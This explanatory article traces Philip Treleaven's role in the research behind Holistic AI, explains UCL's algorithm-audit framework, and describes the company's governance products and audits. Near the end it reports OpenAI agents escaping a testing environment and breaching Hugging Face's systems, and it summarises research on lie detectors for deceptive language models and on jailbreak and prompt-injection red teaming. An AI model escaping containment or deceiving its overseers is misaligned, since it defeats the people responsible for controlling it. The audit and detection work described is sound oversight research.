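# Philip Treleaven and the founding of Holistic AI

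## Who is Philip Treleaven, and what part did he have in founding Holistic AI?

Philip Treleaven, born in Cornwall in 1950, is a British computer scientist. He is Professor of Computing at University College London (UCL) and directs its Financial Computing Centre, according to his contributor page on the OECD's AI website. Holistic AI sells software and services for governing, testing and auditing AI systems. The company grew out of research in UCL's computer science department, and Treleaven wrote several of the papers behind that research with Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim. The company names Koshiyama and Kazim as its founders, but not Treleaven.

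Treleaven earned his doctorate at the University of Manchester with a thesis on computer architecture. His early work was on dataflow machines, computers that run each instruction as soon as its inputs arrive rather than in a fixed sequence. At UCL he turned to finance and founded the university's financial computing research group. His team built one of the first systems for detecting insider dealing on the London Stock Exchange, as well as early fraud detection software. He also helped develop platforms for algorithmic trading, in which programs determine what to buy and sell, and directed a national doctoral training centre in financial computing that produced more than 230 PhDs.

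He also worked with the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises Britain's financial firms, on automating regulation. Some writers credit him with coining "RegTech", the term for software that helps firms comply with rules or helps regulators enforce them. He started UCL's first course on technology entrepreneurship in 1995 and has co-founded several start-ups.

An algorithm audit is a structured examination of an algorithm, and of how an organisation manages it, for legal, ethical and technical risks. An audit of a hiring tool might test whether the tool favours men over women and check whether anyone at the company is responsible for it. AI assurance, which includes audits, is the work of producing evidence that an AI system meets a stated standard, rule or law. A spin-out is a company that commercialises university research. A stricter definition also requires the company to use legally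 protectable intellectual property from that research, such as an invention or software, and it is not obvious that Holistic AI meets this definition.

### From trading algorithms to algorithm audits

The work that led to Holistic AI began in February 2019, when Treleaven, Jeremy Barnett and Koshiyama published "Algorithms: Law and Regulation" in the magazine *Computer*. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024), the main account of the founders' audit method, cites the article for the idea that algorithms are becoming "artificial persons". The law already treats companies this way, so they can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. The argument is that algorithms need a similar legal status because they now do business with people, companies and one another, or act as go-betweens.

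One weakness of the analogy is that a court can order a company to pay damages from its assets, but an algorithm has no assets unless somebody supplies them. A bank might also be glad to create a legal person that takes the blame for bad lending decisions. But whether the algorithm or its owner answers in court, somebody must be able to examine what the algorithm did. By 2024 the emphasis had shifted towards this need. Koshiyama and colleagues made examination their subject and put the legal status of algorithms on a short list of related questions at the end.

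A second motive came from finance. Koshiyama, Firoozye and Treleaven (2020), in *Algorithms in Future Capital Markets*, reviewed the kinds of machine learning likely to change banking and trading, and the problems they might cause. (Nick Firoozye is a mathematician with a long career at banks and trading firms who also teaches at UCL.) A learning algorithm in effect programs itself, so the people who run it may lose track of what it does. The three feared that trading algorithms at different institutions might "conspire" without anybody intending it and produce something like the LIBOR scandal, in which bankers rigged a benchmark interest rate. They also feared that somebody might corrupt the data an algorithm learns from, and gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages.

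The three wrote that financial institutions and regulators were concentrating on whether algorithms were explainable, robust and legal. Explainability and robustness later became two of the four "risk verticals", or kinds of risk, that the founders' audit method tests separately. The paper is dated 29 January 2020, less than nine months before the company was registered. It is the clearest sign that the audit method draws partly on financial computing, Treleaven's own field, as well as on the debate about AI ethics.

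Koshiyama came from that field. His UCL doctoral thesis was *Applications of machine learning methods in financial markets* (Koshiyama, 2020). The Org's short career summary, *Adriano Soares Koshiyama*, lists a placement at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and an internship at Goldman Sachs, both in 2018. He then held research posts at UCL.

Kazim, who held a doctorate in philosophy, took an odder route. He had written an article on how technologies such as AI and blockchain were disrupting the state, and why the social contract needed another look. In a 2022 interview with Behrens, *5 Q’s for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI*, he said that he had come to digital ethics by accident and "ended up" in the computer science department in 2018. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data, broke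 that year. American courts were using algorithms to predict reoffending, and Amazon had dropped a CV-screening tool that was biased against women. Kazim recalled that engineers at UCL were looking for ways to show the public whether an algorithm deserved trust.

Kazim and Koshiyama met at UCL that same year, according to *Emre Kazim*, a profile on the website of the International Curators Forum, an arts organisation. They divided the problem, with Kazim following regulation, policy and questions such as consent, and Koshiyama working on how to test algorithms technically. Holistic AI's company biography, also titled *Emre Kazim*, describes his job in the department as developing an interdisciplinary response to AI ethics. Neither the biography nor the interview identifies who hired him for it, though a senior professor already writing on the regulation of algorithms would be an obvious candidate.

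Kazim told Leavy, in *The Rise of Algorithmic Auditing*, that the company did not take shape for at least two years after he began this work on ethics. He said a "national AI certification service" with links to government, industry and universities followed, and the idea of auditing algorithms grew out of that. He was probably referring to a UK project described on the *University College London* page of the website of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The project was set up to investigate an "Algorithm Certification Service", and its participants included Cisco, Unilever and the Alan Turing Institute.

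The name differs slightly from the one Kazim used, so the match is an inference, but a fairly safe one. Cisco, Unilever and the Turing Institute all appear among the affiliations of the audit paper's 22 authors. The ICO's page and the paper's closing remarks also share a sentence, which calls the work "a first step towards understanding the key components underlying algorithm auditing". The same group of people seems to have produced both the certification project and the paper.

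UCL's own aim in the project was to build a tool for working out the right access level for an audit, meaning how much of a system the auditor may see. An organisation could then use the tool when deciding whether to buy, build or borrow an AI system.

The British government was also involved. Its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched a programme on AI assurance in 2020, and wrote in its blog post *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) that it had worked with a team of UCL researchers on audit. The centre is also listed as an affiliation on the 2024 paper. This helps to explain the paper's long list of authors, whose affiliations include a barristers' chambers, the tax authority HMRC, the London Stock Exchange and the professional body for surveyors. It also means that Treleaven, Koshiyama and Kazim worked out the audit method with people outside the university.

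### When the company began

Holistic AI Limited was incorporated on 20 October 2020, according to the UK's company register, Companies House. Its *Company Overview for HOLISTIC AI LIMITED (12962678)* lists information technology consultancy as one of the firm's lines of business. The company also gives 2020 as its founding year.

Kazim's account to Behrens is harder to reconcile with that date. He said that Koshiyama and his co-authors developed the framework in "Towards Algorithm Auditing", which became a standard reference. The team then piloted the framework, saw that it worked in practice and "spun the company out". Other authors date the paper's preprint to 2021, and Koshiyama, Treleaven and Kazim published a short version of the argument in a post for the OECD on 10 August 2021. If the company came after both the paper and the pilots, the company's founding date should be later.

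Two explanations could reconcile the dates. The framework may have existed as a working document in 2020, with pilots under way, well before its authors posted it. They worked at Cisco, Unilever and a government body, and each may have needed an employer's approval, which could explain the delay. Or the founders may have registered the company early and kept working at UCL during the pilots, fully leaving the university only later. The International Curators Forum's profile gives some support to the second explanation, because it describes Kazim as co-founder of the company and a research fellow at UCL at the same time. Kazim gave neither interviewer a date for the pilots or the name of any organisation that took part, so either explanation remains possible. He may also have simplified the order of events when recounting them, so the incorporation date is the most reliable one.

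### Is Holistic AI a spin-out?

Kazim's description of the company as spun out of UCL is fair in the loose sense, because the founders met there, developed the method there and formed a company to sell services built on it. Whether Holistic AI is a spin-out in the strict sense depends on what the university transferred to the company.

The Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA) drafted a precise test for a national count of such companies. Under HESA's *Spin-out Census C22036* (2024), a spin-out must exploit intellectual property that came out of a university's research and that the law could protect, for example by patent or copyright, even if nobody has secured that protection yet. A firm that takes on a university's staff and their expertise but receives no protectable property is not a spin-out under this test.

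Holistic AI may or may not count as a spin-out under HESA's definition. Its founding asset was a method, which the founders published. Copyright protects a paper's wording but not the procedure it describes, so the company would not qualify if Koshiyama and Kazim took only the framework and their own expertise from UCL. It would qualify if it took over code they had written as UCL researchers, because HESA counts copyright in software as protectable. Such code may have existed, since UCL's part in the certification project was to build a tool. Koshiyama's time as a doctoral student would make no difference, because HESA also counts a student's company as a spin-out when it exploits protectable research.

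Under HESA's rules, a spin-out is founded when the intellectual property passes to the firm, regardless of when the firm was incorporated. A company incorporated in October 2020 could therefore have "spun out" some months later without any contradiction between the dates.

In the history on its website, Holistic AI says it began at UCL and emphasises its research roots, but it doesn't mention any transfer of intellectual property from UCL to the company. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, has announced what it calls the first complete register of UK university spin-outs (*World-leading register of UK university spin-outs published*). An entry there would be good evidence that UCL regards Holistic AI as one of its spin-outs. Without that evidence, it is safer to describe Holistic AI as a company that grew out of research at UCL.

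### Treleaven's part

Treleaven's part in the research is documented. He is the first-named author of the 2019 article on law and regulation, written when Koshiyama was still a doctoral student and before Kazim was named on any of these papers. He co-wrote the 2020 paper on capital markets and the OECD post of August 2021, each with two others, and is named before Kazim on the OECD post. On the 2024 paper he is listed third of 22 authors, directly after the two founders and ahead of everyone from the partner organisations.

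An author's place in a list is poor evidence of what that author did, and customs differ between fields. The text of the 2024 paper is better evidence of Treleaven's part. Koshiyama and colleagues return to the "artificial persons" of the 2019 article, compare algorithm audits with financial audits from the abstract onwards, and call for "RegTech-inspired solutions and business models". These concerns match Treleaven's years of work on automating financial regulation, which makes it likely that he helped to shape how the group thought about the problem. The resemblance does not prove who wrote which passage, because Barnett, who is also an author of both papers, could have brought the legal material, and Koshiyama knew finance well.

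Kazim gives Koshiyama the main credit for the framework. He told Behrens that Koshiyama had developed it with co-authors, and told Leavy that Koshiyama was the lead author who put it together. Neither interview mentions Treleaven.

Firoozye is the person most likely to have guided Koshiyama's doctoral research from week to week. He lists Koshiyama among his own doctoral students and writes that UCL has almost no other professors working on algorithmic trading. His list gives the date 2019, a year before the catalogued date of the thesis, but such gaps often arise only because one source uses the date of the examination and another the date of the final deposit. Treleaven might seem the natural supervisor because he ran the university's financial computing centre, the thesis was about finance, and the two published together while Koshiyama was a student.

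Treleaven may still have supervised Koshiyama jointly with Firoozye. British doctoral students commonly have two supervisors, and Firoozye describes his own advising as voluntary and unpaid, so a salaried professor such as Treleaven may well have held the formal role. The capital markets paper, written by student, adviser and senior professor, is typical of joint supervision, though colleagues also write papers together without it. The thesis acknowledgements would be the natural place to check. The present evidence shows that Treleaven was Koshiyama's senior colleague and co-author, but calling him Koshiyama's supervisor would be a guess.

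The case for calling Treleaven a founder is much weaker. The company's history describes two researchers from different disciplines, Koshiyama and Kazim. Kazim's own accounts match this. So does a trade-press profile in AI Magazine (2026), which says two researchers came together at UCL and dates the founding to 2020, though the magazine may have taken this from the company. The OECD's website provides less direct evidence. Its page *Emre Kazim* describes Kazim as co-founder of Holistic AI, while its page on Treleaven lists only his posts at UCL.

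The posts listed on Kazim's OECD page also suggest that Treleaven and the company stopped working together as it grew. He co-wrote the first, in August 2021, but he is not named on the next two, from September 2022 and July 2024. The founders' co-authors on those two include Airlie Hilliard, who led the company's research on policy and governance. Three posts are a small sample, and Treleaven was still named on the journal paper of May 2024. But that paper came out of the earlier collaboration, so it doesn't necessarily mean that he was still working with the company.

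Treleaven's absence from the published accounts of Holistic AI's founding is good evidence that he was not a founder, because a company that advertises its academic origins would have every reason to name a well-known UCL professor among its founders. It is much weaker evidence that he did not invest or advise, since founding stories seldom list shareholders and almost never mention people who gave early help without a title. He might have advised the founders informally, introduced them to Cisco or Unilever, or bought shares without appearing in these accounts. His record of starting companies makes an advisory role easy to believe, but none of the accounts describes him as an adviser, director or investor. A directorship or shareholding would appear in the company's filings at Companies House, so those filings, rather than the founders' recollections, could settle whether he had either.

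## How does the auditing method developed at UCL work?

Koshiyama, Kazim, Treleaven and their co-authors described their auditing method in a 2024 paper in the journal *Royal Society Open Science*. The method sets out what an auditor can examine in an algorithm, how much access to the system each examination requires, and how developers can fix the faults. They chiefly had predictive models in mind, which take in facts about a case, such as a job applicant's qualifications, and return a score or a yes-or-no decision.

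### From building a system to vouching for it

The framework has four activities. In development, a team builds and documents the system. In assessment, the auditor tests how it behaves. Mitigation means repairing the faults, and assurance ends with a declaration that the system meets the relevant standard. A repair often requires the team to retrain the model, which then needs a fresh assessment, so assessment and mitigation tend to repeat.

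Development has five stages, each of which gives the auditor something different to inspect:

1. **Data and task setup.** The team collects data and decides what the model should predict. The auditor can check whether the data represent every group in the population.
2. **Feature pre-processing.** The team turns raw data into the variables the model will use. Some may stand in for a protected characteristic, as a neighbourhood can for race.
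3. **Model selection.** The team compares candidate models and chooses one. The auditor can ask whether a simpler one would have done.
4. **Post-processing and reporting.** The team sets the score at which a "maybe" becomes a "yes" and adds explanations. The auditor can measure bias in the resulting decisions.
5. **Deployment.** The system goes into use, and somebody has to watch for concept drift, a change in the world that makes the patterns the model learned unreliable.

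The most thorough audit begins with interviews about what the business wants from the system. The auditor then examines the system with its developers and writes a report with recommendations. The developers make changes, and a second audit checks whether the changes worked. In the lightest version, the developers assess themselves against a checklist and receive suggestions.

Koshiyama and colleagues would combine test results, which aren't enough for assurance on their own, with a review of who is liable when something goes wrong and an assessment of the system's effects on people. The auditor would then find the standards that apply in the system's sector and keep a trail of documents to support a certificate or, eventually, an insurance policy. The paper leaves some practical questions open, including whether one certificate should cover a whole system and whether the certifier should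 be separate from the auditor.

### Four kinds of risk

The auditor tests four risk verticals separately: robustness, fairness, explainability and privacy.

A robustness test measures how much small changes to the input can worsen a model's predictions. Let x be the input, f(x) the model's prediction, y the true answer and L a penalty for being wrong. Error is ordinarily measured as the average of L(y, f(x)) over many cases. For the robustness test, the auditor finds the small change δ that raises the penalty most in each case, then averages L(y, f(x + δ)). If the second average is much larger than the first, the model is fragile, even if it is accurate on unaltered inputs. One remedy is adversarial training, in which developers add such altered cases to the training data.

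In *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) found fragility in two commercial hiring tools, Crystal and Humantic AI, which infer job applicants' personalities from CVs or social media. They recruited 94 graduate students and submitted their details in different forms. Crystal often gave different scores to the same CV depending on whether it arrived as a PDF or as plain text. Both products gave substantially different results for a person's CV and LinkedIn profile, although employers could use either to rank candidates.

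The simplest fairness test compares how often the system selects people from different groups. If the training data contain too few people from one group, developers can include that group's records more often or give them more weight.

To test explainability, an auditor can shuffle one variable's values among the cases and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. A large fall means the model relies heavily on that variable. Koshiyama and colleagues illustrate this with a mortgage model whose inputs did not include the applicant's sex. Income and loan amount still affected its decisions about women significantly more than its decisions about men. A developer could switch to a model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, or add a tool that explains individual decisions.

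A common privacy test is membership inference, in which the auditor tries to work out from the model's responses whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For a model trained on patients with one disease, a correct guess would reveal that person's diagnosis. Differential privacy reduces the risk by adding random noise during training, so no single record has much effect on the model.

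In a later summary for the OECD, Koshiyama and colleagues list a fifth vertical, efficacy, which is the risk that a system does its job badly, particularly on new data. The 2024 paper treats accuracy as part of robustness. Separating the two makes sense, because a hiring tool that gives every applicant the same score is stable and treats all groups alike, but is useless for choosing between them.

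### The seven levels of access

The tests an auditor can run depend on what the company will reveal. Computer scientists often distinguish "black-box" audits, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, from "white-box" audits, in which the auditor sees everything. Koshiyama and colleagues replace these two categories with seven levels of access, each including the ones below it.

| Level | What the auditor gains | What the auditor can now test | Recommended oversight |
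|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Documents and developers' answers, but no use of the system | Compliance with a checklist | Guidelines |
| 2. Model | Ability to submit made-up inputs and see the outputs | Resistance to attack; which variables matter | External audit or certification |
| 3. Inputs | The real input data x, and so the predictions f(x) | Selection rates by group; membership inference | External audit |
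| 4. Outcomes | The true outcomes y | Accuracy; error rates by group; concept drift | External audit |
| 5. Parameters | Ability to adjust the model's settings θ | Stability of predictions, explanations and bias measures | External audit |
| 6. Objective | The goal L that the model learned to pursue | Stress tests; the trade-off between bias and accuracy | Internal or external audit |
| 7. Everything | The model's type and structure, with full documentation | The choice of model and its security | Internal audit |

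Low levels can still reveal a good deal. Rhea and colleagues needed only Level 2, since they submitted CVs and compared the scores.

The recommendations for oversight are harder to accept because they would leave some of the most dangerous systems to the least independent auditors. The paper reserves full access mainly for internal auditors and in-house consultants, because outsiders would need agreements on confidentiality and intellectual property. It also recommends full access for systems with medium to high risks, and its example at Level 7 is a self-driving vehicle. To address the confidentiality problem for the most capable AI systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that part of an outside team inspect sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

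The scale also rests on the assumption that feedback becomes more accurate and detailed as access increases. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) give reason to qualify this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's access to a model's internals, number of queries, and size. One task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, using 1,650 small models. More access to the internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor already has.

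The result was different when the auditor had to catch a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The auditing networks did no better than chance when they saw only the yes-or-no predictions, and seeing the model's internal layers helped most. The right level of access therefore depends on what the auditor is checking. But Goyal and colleagues' scale covers increasingly deep access to a model's layers and doesn't include the true outcomes, so their experiments don't show what an auditor gains by moving from Level 3 to Level 4, which can change the verdict on a hiring tool.

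### An invented hiring example

Suppose that a tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups. These figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Selected | 40 | 20 |
| Qualified | 50 | 25 |
| Qualified and selected | 36 | 18 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 20% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 72% | 72% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 8% | 2.7% |

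At Level 3 the auditor sees the applications and the tool's decisions, but not who was qualified. The impact ratio is the selection rate for group B divided by the higher rate for group A: 20% ÷ 40% = 0.5. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2021) lists a rule that treats a difference of more than two standard deviations from the expected selection rate as unfair. Here an even split would give group B 30 selections instead of 20. The shortfall is about three standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

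At Level 4 the auditor also learns who was qualified, and the tool looks much better. It selected 36 of the 50 qualified people in group A and 18 of the 25 in group B, or 72% of each. The framework also includes the average odds difference, which is the average of two gaps between the groups' selection rates, one for qualified people and one for unqualified people. These gaps are zero and 5.3 percentage points, so the result is about 2.7 points.

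The two verdicts conflict because the groups contain different proportions of qualified people. If q is that proportion, then:

selection rate = q × (rate for qualified people) + (1 − q) × (rate for unqualified people)

Suppose a tool selects qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and unqualified people at a lower rate that is also the same in both. The group with more qualified people will always have the higher selection rate. Group B has only 25 qualified people, so to raise its selections to 40, the tool would have to pick at least 15 unqualified ones. Koshiyama and colleagues accept that no algorithm can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once.

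Neither figure settles whether the tool is fair. The impact ratio does not show whether qualified people in group B lost out. The 72% figure does, but only if the employer has judged correctly who is qualified. Kazim and colleagues note that this information must come from some other process, such as people screening the applications by hand, and those people may be biased. Suppose the screeners overlooked 15 qualified people in group B, none of whom the tool selected. The tool would then have selected 18 of 40 qualified people, or 45%, and the apparent equality between the groups would be a result of the screeners' mistakes. The 72% figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 25 qualified people, and a standard 95% confidence interval for group B's rate runs from about 52% to 86%.

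The choice of access level therefore matters for hiring, and the founders' papers differ on it. In 2021 Kazim and colleagues recommended a high level of access for recruitment systems because of the risks. The 2024 paper gives recruitment as the typical application for Level 3, where an auditor could calculate the 0.5 but not the 72%.

### Trade-offs and the meaning of a pass

Improving one vertical can make another worse, and Koshiyama and colleagues concede that there is "hardly" ever a solution, "only trade-offs to be managed". One of their charts plots possible versions of a model by accuracy and by the difference in selection rates between groups. They allow a difference of up to 0.1 in either direction and require an accuracy of at least 0.53, and only three versions meet both conditions. The invented hiring tool, with a difference of 0.2, would fail however accurate it was.

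They suggest that designers set these limits by consulting the business and its users and reviewing the standards, regulations and good practice in the field. This is sensible, but it means that whether a system passes depends partly on where someone chose to set the limits.

A company that protects privacy by not collecting data on race or sex also makes discrimination harder to detect, because an auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to which. A single change can also both help and harm privacy. In another illustration, removing the less important variables cuts their number from 20 to 8, so the system needs less personal information, but the simpler model may be easier for an outsider to reverse-engineer.

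Passing an audit also doesn't show that a system complies with rules the auditor didn't test. Koshiyama and colleagues make this point in the OECD summary and add that a general audit would probably not meet the specific demands of either of the two audit laws they discuss. A hiring tool could pass a bias audit and still breach data protection law. In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) draws a related warning from workplace safety audits, which sometimes became box-ticking exercises and gave people a false sense of security. Level 1 audits seem most exposed to this danger because they depend on checklists and the developers' own answers.

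The larger weakness is a lack of evidence that the method works. The 2024 paper is a survey and a proposal and reports no measured results from the pilots that Kazim mentioned. The 2021 article on recruitment explains how the framework would apply to hiring tools but does not audit one. Many of the individual tests come from established research, so the doubt is mostly about the framework as a whole. Neither paper shows that two auditors using the framework would reach the same conclusion, or that systems cause less harm after an audit.

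### Language models and AI agents

The notation f(x) and y suits a model that makes one prediction with one right answer. A language model writes text, and a request for a cover letter has many acceptable answers, so there is often no y to compare with the output. There may be no selection rate either, so researchers have had to find other things to measure.

Auditors can use matched pairs of prompts instead of the selection rate. Wu, Cho and colleagues' *AgentGraph*, a system from Holistic AI and UCL, includes tests that change only the demographic details in a prompt, such as a person's race or gender, and compare the responses. It also checks for hallucination, in which a model makes things up, and other kinds of failure that the four verticals do not name.

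Deception is another new target of auditing. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors for four open language models, using replies in which each model had either answered honestly or lied on instruction. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with access to one of the model's internal layers scored 0.92 after training on only 100 examples, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by a detector without that access after training on 3,000. With full access and all the data, the average was 0.99, but it fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. An auditor who relied on such a detector could therefore clear a model that lies in ways the detector was not trained on.

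AI agents require a bigger change. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search or a program that runs code. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the same open language model alone and inside a team of six agents that analysed an online shop's sales. Some weaknesses appeared only when the model worked as an agent, and others only when it worked alone. The experiment covered one model and one team of agents, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but it shows that an auditor cannot assume that results from testing the model alone hold for the agent. Treleaven and Koshiyama both co-wrote the study, so Treleaven was still doing research with people from the company after the 2024 paper.

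The researchers used their own tool to break the agents' work into steps they could attack. *AgentSeer* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool draws two diagrams from the log of an agent system's run. The first shows every action in order, and the second shows how the agents, tools and memory connect. The auditor can then test each action separately, including messages between agents and items retrieved from memory. The original framework was used to test a model, while this method tests individual steps in a longer process and uses the log as the main evidence.

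Logs can be very long, so Wu and colleagues use a language model to turn them into a diagram. The model can make mistakes, so they link every item in the diagram to the log lines that support it, which lets a person check it. AgentSeer avoids this problem by using fixed rules to read the log. Practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) had similar worries about AI agents that help with audits, and wanted to know whether the agents' test scenarios were up to date and how reliably they detected failures. The paper recommends that auditors record which version of each auditing agent they used and evaluate these agents regularly.

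AI auditors that share the same underlying technology may also share its blind spots, so using more of them isn't a complete answer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which adding more such auditors eventually stops reducing the chance of missing a fault. Under the paper's protocol, a named human who has the authority to withhold approval must sign the final opinion. The protocol begins with an inventory of each agent's identity, tools, memory and credentials, meaning the keys and permissions that let it into other systems. None of the seven access levels covers credentials specifically, although credentials largely determine how much damage an agent can do.

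Audits of these systems also go out of date quickly. Koshiyama and colleagues already recommended continuous monitoring and repeated audits. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. They would also examine the whole company rather than one system, including its security, its decision-making and the AI it uses internally. They define four levels of assurance, of which the top two are not yet feasible. These levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas the UCL levels describe what the auditor may see.

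Outside auditors still often get much less access than these proposals call for. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They were not allowed to query the main model involved, so they lacked even Level 2 access to it.

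## What does Holistic AI sell?

Holistic AI's main product is an AI governance platform, software that an organisation uses to list its AI systems, assess their risks and record compliance. The company's staff also carry out audits, which were its first service.

### The platform in late 2026

Holistic AI's *An End-to-End AI Governance Platform* names the platform's three parts Identify, Protect and Enforce. Identify finds and lists AI systems, Protect tests them, and Enforce handles approvals and compliance. The first five rows below cover the platform, and the last covers the audit service.

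| Service | What the customer supplies | What the software or staff do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unapproved AI | Read-only access to cloud accounts, code and online office software | The software scans for AI systems and scores each one | A ranked list of systems to review |
| Inventory | Owners, purposes and missing documents | The software groups related files and models into one entry | A register that stays up to date |
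| Risk assessment | Access to the system and details of its use | The software runs tests before and after launch | Test results and warnings |
| Red teaming | Access to a model or agent | The software attacks it to find weaknesses | A record of which attacks worked |
| Matching to laws | Company policies and people to approve decisions | The software links each legal requirement to a check | Evidence for auditors and regulators |
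| Audit | Documents, staff time and an agreed level of access | Staff test the system and recommend fixes | A report and, if the system passes, a declaration |

Holistic AI worked with the drug company GSK to develop its tool for finding "shadow AI", the industry's term for AI that staff use without approval. According to Holistic AI's *Shadow AI Solution*, the tool puts whatever it finds in a holding area, separate from the approved inventory. Someone then uploads the missing details, such as a supplier's contract, and moves the item into the inventory. Holistic AI gives the example of a financial firm whose first scan finds a credit-scoring model that a regional team installed six months earlier. The model has been making lending decisions without being tested for bias, and the firm's AI governance team did not know it existed.

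The company says the risk score puts systems that deal with clients or handle sensitive data first, but its own sample screen does not fit this well. The top score of 90% goes to an internal testing system still in development, ahead of a fraud detection system at 75%. The explanation beside the 90% is that the code clearly depends on a machine learning service, which is evidence that the item is AI but not that it could hurt anyone. The screen may only be a careless mock-up, but a buyer would want to know whether the score measures how likely an item is to be AI or how much harm it could do.

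The scan also covers only the accounts the customer connects. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot on a personal phone would probably leave no trace in them.

The software offers more than 40 tests for problems such as bias, hallucination and loss of privacy, according to Holistic AI's *AI Governance that Accelerates Transformation*. Its red teaming includes jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A module called Agent Graph maps how agents, tools and data connect, then tests them. It shares its name and approach with the AgentGraph research system from Holistic AI and UCL, so it very likely came from that work.

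The software matches a system to a law by linking each requirement to a control, such as a test or a manager's approval, and storing the evidence. One sample screen has evidence attached to Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns risk management. The software can also hold back a launch until the right person approves it. The software should save clerical work, but somebody still has to judge whether each document is good enough to satisfy a regulator.

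Guardian Agents supervise other AI agents while they work. Sentinel Agents watch each action and raise an alarm when one breaks the customer's policy. Operative Agents can block the action or refer it to a person, and they limit which tools an agent uses and how much it spends. Holistic AI advertises its scanning as read-only, with nothing to install, but Guardian Agents work through a software kit that sits in the path of an agent's actions. This gives them much more power over the customer's systems than the scanning has, and a false alarm could stop legitimate work.

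### An audit from start to finish

Kazim described the audit process to Behrens in 2022. For a hiring tool, the auditors would first ask where the employer uses it and who in the business is responsible for it. They would then choose the relevant risks, which for hiring include bias, privacy and explainability. For a trading algorithm, Kazim saw "no point in assessing its bias" and would concentrate on robustness and performance.

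If the tests suggested that the hiring tool was biased, the auditors would investigate further and recommend fixes. Once the employer made them, the auditors would declare the system assured. Kazim compared this to a medical diagnosis rather than a financial audit, which usually just records the state of things. The auditors would also examine the documentation and ask whether the company had good control over its systems.

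By September 2023, Holistic AI had made the service more formal, according to a case study on the British government's website. It had added a triage step, in which staff document the system and rate its risk from low to high, and it could give conditional assurance before all repairs were finished. Customers could choose whether the audit covered one kind of risk or all five, whereas in Kazim's account the auditors choose the risks relevant to the system. An employer could therefore have a hiring tool audited without having it checked for bias.

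The company has also used the UCL access levels commercially. Starling Bank, a British online bank, hired it to audit the software that verifies new customers' faces. Holistic AI asked for Level 2 access, which let the auditors use the software without seeing customer data. At that level, auditors can submit their own photographs, for which they know the right answers, but they cannot measure how often the software makes mistakes with the bank's real customers.

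MindBridge, whose AI helps auditors examine company accounts, gave Holistic AI full Level 7 access. Holistic AI checked more than 60 algorithms for privacy, explainability and robustness, according to *MindBridge achieves white-box AI audit assurance with Holistic AI*. The founders' 2024 paper reserves that level of access mainly for internal auditors, but MindBridge had good reason to let outsiders in, because the regulators and audit firms that needed to trust its algorithms lacked the skills to evaluate them.

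### Audits that the public can read

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a summary of a bias audit. Holistic AI's *Summary of Results for Sense's Chatbot* (2024) is one such summary, for a chatbot made by the recruitment software company Sense. The audit of 8 July 2024 examined the chatbot for differences by gender and ethnicity. The chatbot's stated distribution date was eight months earlier, on 8 November 2023, so it was probably already in use.

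For these audits, Holistic AI calculates impact ratios with the city's formulas. If a tool gives a yes or no, the formula compares selection rates, as in the invented hiring example. If it gives scores, the formula instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

The client receives more than the public does. Hired, a job marketplace, got a full report and recommendations as well as the public summary, according to *Hired achieves NYC Bias Audit compliance with Holistic AI*. An applicant who reads only the summary can check its arithmetic, but can't tell what the auditors recommended or whether the client followed their advice.

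The company's best-known audit is of Wikipedia. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for an outside audit every year, and Holistic AI carried out Wikipedia's first in 2024. Bri, HaeB and colleagues (2024) reported the findings in *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"*, an article for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. The site had not provided its terms of use in every official language, a breach that affected eight countries, including Italy and Poland, but that the auditors considered non-material. They wanted the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, to control the translations itself, because volunteers might accidentally change the meaning. They also recommended separate terms for the EU, but the Foundation promised only to make its existing terms "less US-centric".

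This work drew more on the legal and organisational side of the founders' method than on its technical tests. Holistic AI's announcement quoted a Foundation lawyer, who listed complaint handling, transparency reporting and risk assessment among the subjects and thanked the auditors for speaking with volunteers.

In 2024 Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative opinion on any duty, but in 2025 it had the highest share of negative opinions, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Holistic AI probably did the second audit too, since Albert (2025) found in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that only X and AliExpress had changed auditors among the nineteen services with two rounds of reports.

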